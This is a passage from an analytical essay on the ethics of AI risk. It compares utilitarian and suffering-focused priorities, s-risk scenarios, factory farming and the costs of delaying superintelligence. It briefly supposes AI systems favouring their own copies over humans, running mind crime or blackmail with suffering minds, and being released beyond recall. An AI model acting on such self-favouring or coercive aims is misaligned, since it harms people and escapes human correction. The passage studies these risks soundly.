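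A utilitarian can also use the 99.99% compromise to argue against the essay. Keeping humanity alive takes only 0.01% of the available resources. That is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of ruining the whole future, through a war with people or a mistake about whether AI systems are conscious, by as little as 0.01 percentage points. Secretly releasing a system that no one can recall would therefore be a terrible gamble by utilitarian standards. The utilitarian can also give the same reasons against violence as suffering-focused writers, since nobody would trust a company whose staff might betray the public whenever their calculations favoured it. These reasons still depend on the calculations, however, which would probably be the essay's objection to them.

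Their alternative is a theory called Eigenism, on which each of us should weight other individuals' welfare by how closely connected we are to them:

value, for me = Σ (connection to me × welfare)

This would change all three parts of the comparison. If my connection to an average person is 0.1 and to a chicken 0.001, chickens count for a hundredth of what they did relative to people, and human extinction becomes far worse than factory farming. But if my connection to a farmer in Malawi is only 0.01, her poverty counts for a tenth as much as the same poverty nearby, so someone who adopts the theory to protect humanity also has less reason to buy bed nets.

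Weighting welfare by connection could also backfire if AI systems adopted it, as AI Frontiers seems to advocate. An AI system may be more closely connected to its own copies than to any human. If it weighted welfare by its own connections, it would favour AI systems even when impartial utilitarianism would not. To avoid this, its designers would have to make it use people's connections instead of its own, and decide which people's connections to use.

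### Preventing futures full of suffering

Some AI safety researchers worry less about extinction than about severe suffering if minds continue to exist. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. They distinguish futures where a small fraction of an enormous population suffers terribly from futures where unhappy lives outnumber happy ones. A total utilitarian might accept the first if there were enough happiness elsewhere, but would want to avoid the second, whatever that required, if it lasted long enough to make total welfare across all time negative.

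They describe three ways in which a superintelligence could cause this:

- *Suffering subroutines.* Pain evolved because it is useful for controlling behaviour. A system that builds billions of simpler workers might give them something like pain for the same reason.
- *Mind crime.* A system might run simulations of people to study them, or of evolution to learn how life develops, in enough detail for the simulated creatures to suffer. It might also create suffering minds to blackmail anyone who cares about them.
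- *Flawed realisation.* A system might learn human values almost correctly but with one terrible mistake, such as giving too much weight to punishment.

A superintelligence indifferent to people would probably kill them and might have little use for other minds. One with nearly human values would fill its world with minds, and a small error in those values could make their lives hellish. Research that turns an indifferent system into a nearly aligned one could therefore lower the risk of extinction but raise the risk of vast suffering. Sotala and Gloor still expect general alignment research to reduce both risks, because almost nobody wants a future full of suffering and an aligned system would try to prevent one.

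They also recommend work aimed specifically at the worst outcomes. One idea is a fallback goal, a simple and modest aim that takes over if the main one fails its safety checks. Another, from Yudkowsky, is never to give a system a complete description of what people value. If a system tries to maximise such a description, a single reversed sign could make it pursue the worst possible world. Without the description, it can't work out what that world would be.

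Happy futures are likelier than miserable ones, because people want good things for themselves and hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. Shulman adds that if pleasure and pain take equally few resources to produce, a few well-meaning groups producing as much pleasure as possible could outweigh a great deal of accidental suffering. Sotala and Gloor answer that competition can push everyone towards results that nobody wants, and they mention Bostrom's worry that the most productive digital workers might be anxious or unhappy. These arguments don't establish how probable miserable futures are, but even a low probability may be enough to make preventing them the best AI safety work for someone who gives suffering priority.

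### Improving the future people would have

MacAskill's 2025 essay series, *Better Futures*, argues for a third aim, which is to improve the future we will have if we survive. He treats the value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future will be if we do. Suppose the chance is 80%, and that an average surviving future would be a tenth as good as the best one we could realistically reach. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best. Making survival certain raises it to 10%, while making surviving futures twice as good raises it to 16%. These figures don't account for how hard each change would be, and improving humanity's values may be much harder than preventing an accident. But they show that survival can be the smaller part of the problem even when the risk of extinction is high.

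Factory farming is a good test, because people already have the power to end it and haven't. Technology could help end it or make it harder to end. Sotala and Gloor report an argument by Ben West that people are "not evil, just lazy": they factory-farm animals because it is the cheapest way to produce meat. If AI helped researchers grow meat from cells for less than a chicken costs, most people might stop buying chickens without changing their minds about anything. But AI could also make chicken much cheaper, by running sheds with fewer workers and breeding birds that grow even faster. Cell-grown meat would then have to compete with that lower price.

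Even a successfully aligned superintelligence would keep factory farms running if it did what most people want today, since most people want cheap meat. Sotala and Gloor warn that a system built to care only about humans could be indifferent to every other mind. If such a system also made its instructions permanent, people who changed their views on animals a century later might be unable to change those instructions.

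With Fish's weights, the world totals +4.74 billion full-welfare years a year without farms and −6.51 billion with them. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving AI, and farming has a 70% chance of ending if humanity survives. The expected total if humanity survives is then 0.7 × 4.74 − 0.3 × 6.51 = 1.37 billion a year. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 14 million a year. Raising the chance that farming ends by one point adds 0.9 × 0.01 × 11.25 billion, or about 100 million, which is roughly seven times as much. With neuron weights, farming subtracts only about 0.1 billion a year, and a one-point increase in the chance of survival is worth about fifty times as much as a one-point increase in the chance that farming ends.

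The choice of aim therefore follows from disagreements that have little to do with AI:

| View | Aim it puts first |
|---|---|
| Person-affecting, death is a loss | Preventing extinction |
| Total, neuron weights | Preventing extinction, unless most surviving futures would fall far short of the best |
| Total, Fish's weights | Improving values, including attitudes to animals |
| Total, AI successors probably as happy as people | Making sure that whoever inherits the future has good experiences |
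| Asymmetry, or negative utilitarianism | Preventing vast suffering |
| Lexical, agony outweighs any happiness | Preventing vast suffering |

Some projects serve several aims. Research into which systems can suffer, for example, helps people avoid creating miserable minds and judge whether replacement would be a loss. General alignment research mostly serves the first aim. The table helps least in deciding whether to slow AI development, because a delay affects all the aims together.

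### Delaying advanced AI by a year

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium, and cites polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A one-year delay is a more modest proposal, and its downsides are easier to estimate.

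If advanced AI would have cured diseases, ended poverty and replaced farms, these are the things that continue for an extra year:

- About 62 million people die, at the current rate of 170,000 a day. About 4.9 million of them are children under five.
- About 811 million people stay in extreme poverty, with a shortfall of 324 million full-welfare years.
- Farmed animals subtract 11.25 billion full-welfare years with Fish's weights, or about 0.1 billion with neuron weights.

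It doesn't matter much whether AI would solve these problems at once. If ending poverty took ten years after AI arrived, delaying AI by a year would still add a year of poverty, which would come at the end of those ten years.

If only people now alive are counted, a one-year delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.2 to 0.25 percentage points. This assumes that AI would end extreme poverty and child mortality but leave lifespans otherwise unchanged. The delay would then lose 0.38 to 0.5 billion full-welfare years, and extinction would lose 199 billion.

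The required cut is larger if AI would also stop people from ageing. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. Launching it at once therefore increases life expectancy even if there is a 97% chance that it kills everyone, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

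That calculation compares launching now with never launching. For a delay of one year, what matters is how many people die while they wait. At 62 million out of 8.3 billion, each person has on average a 0.75% chance of missing the cure. If the risk from AI is 10% now and *p* a year later, then, leaving aside the ordinary year that people live in the meantime, waiting is better when

0.9925 × (1 − p) > 0.9

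so *p* has to be below about 9.3%, a cut of 0.7 points. Barnett reaches a similar figure for a ten-year pause, which he thinks would cost about 680 million lives, or 8.3% of everyone alive. If the risk is only 0.38% to begin with, even removing it completely wouldn't justify a year's wait on this view.

Bostrom's own model is much less favourable to waiting. He assumes that people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year. That matches the average of 40 years left, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times the real number. Most people now alive will die decades from now, when the young have grown old. This overestimate of early deaths matters most for short delays. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best waiting time of about eight months. With a death rate of 1% a year, which allows for some ageing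 during the wait, it gives more than eight years.

For a total utilitarian, a year of delay loses more welfare, but extinction would also lose more. Suppose a good outcome puts all 8.3 billion people at level 1 and ends farming. With Fish's weights, each year of delay then loses about 14.8 billion full-welfare years. The future is worth about 4 trillion full-welfare years if humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every later century, and about 830 trillion if that risk is 0.1%.

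| Who counts, and what AI would bring | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| People now alive; no extreme poverty or child mortality | 0.2 to 0.25 points |
| People now alive; no ageing, with a 10% risk at the start | 0.7 points |
| Everyone; later risk of 20% a century | about 0.4 points |
| Everyone; later risk of 0.1% a century | about 0.002 points |

The last row shows why many longtermists favour delay. A year is only a billionth of a future that lasts a billion years, so a tiny reduction in risk makes up for a year's delay. This holds even if each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives, an estimate that Sotala and Gloor cite.

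Barnett's argument applies to the last two rows. If the AI systems that replaced us would produce half as much welfare as we would, the required cuts in extinction risk double. If they would produce as much, no cut can justify the wait for a total utilitarian, and only the interests of people now alive could support it. The rows also assume that farming ends. If AI would make it permanent, a total utilitarian who uses Fish's weights has no reason to protect the surviving future, but she might still support a delay that gave people time to change the values the AI would be given.

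Bostrom points out that, among people now alive, the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and are less able to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch of superintelligence. A farmer whose welfare is 0.2 and could soon be 1 has more reason to accept the risk than a comfortable thirty-year-old at 0.8. Haggstrom, who is 58 and thinks the race to superintelligence affects his chances of living to 65, calls acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Much of his disagreement with Bostrom may be about how high the risk is and how much a delay would lower it.

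Nobody has measured that second quantity. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He would therefore move quickly until that point, then pause for some months or a few years before using the system widely. A leading developer could pause alone by giving up part of its lead, though he thinks current leads are only a few months. He warns that a longer government ban could push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or let computing power build up so that progress resumes with a dangerous jump. In that case, the 62 million deaths would still occur during a year's delay, and the risk of extinction might rise over that year.
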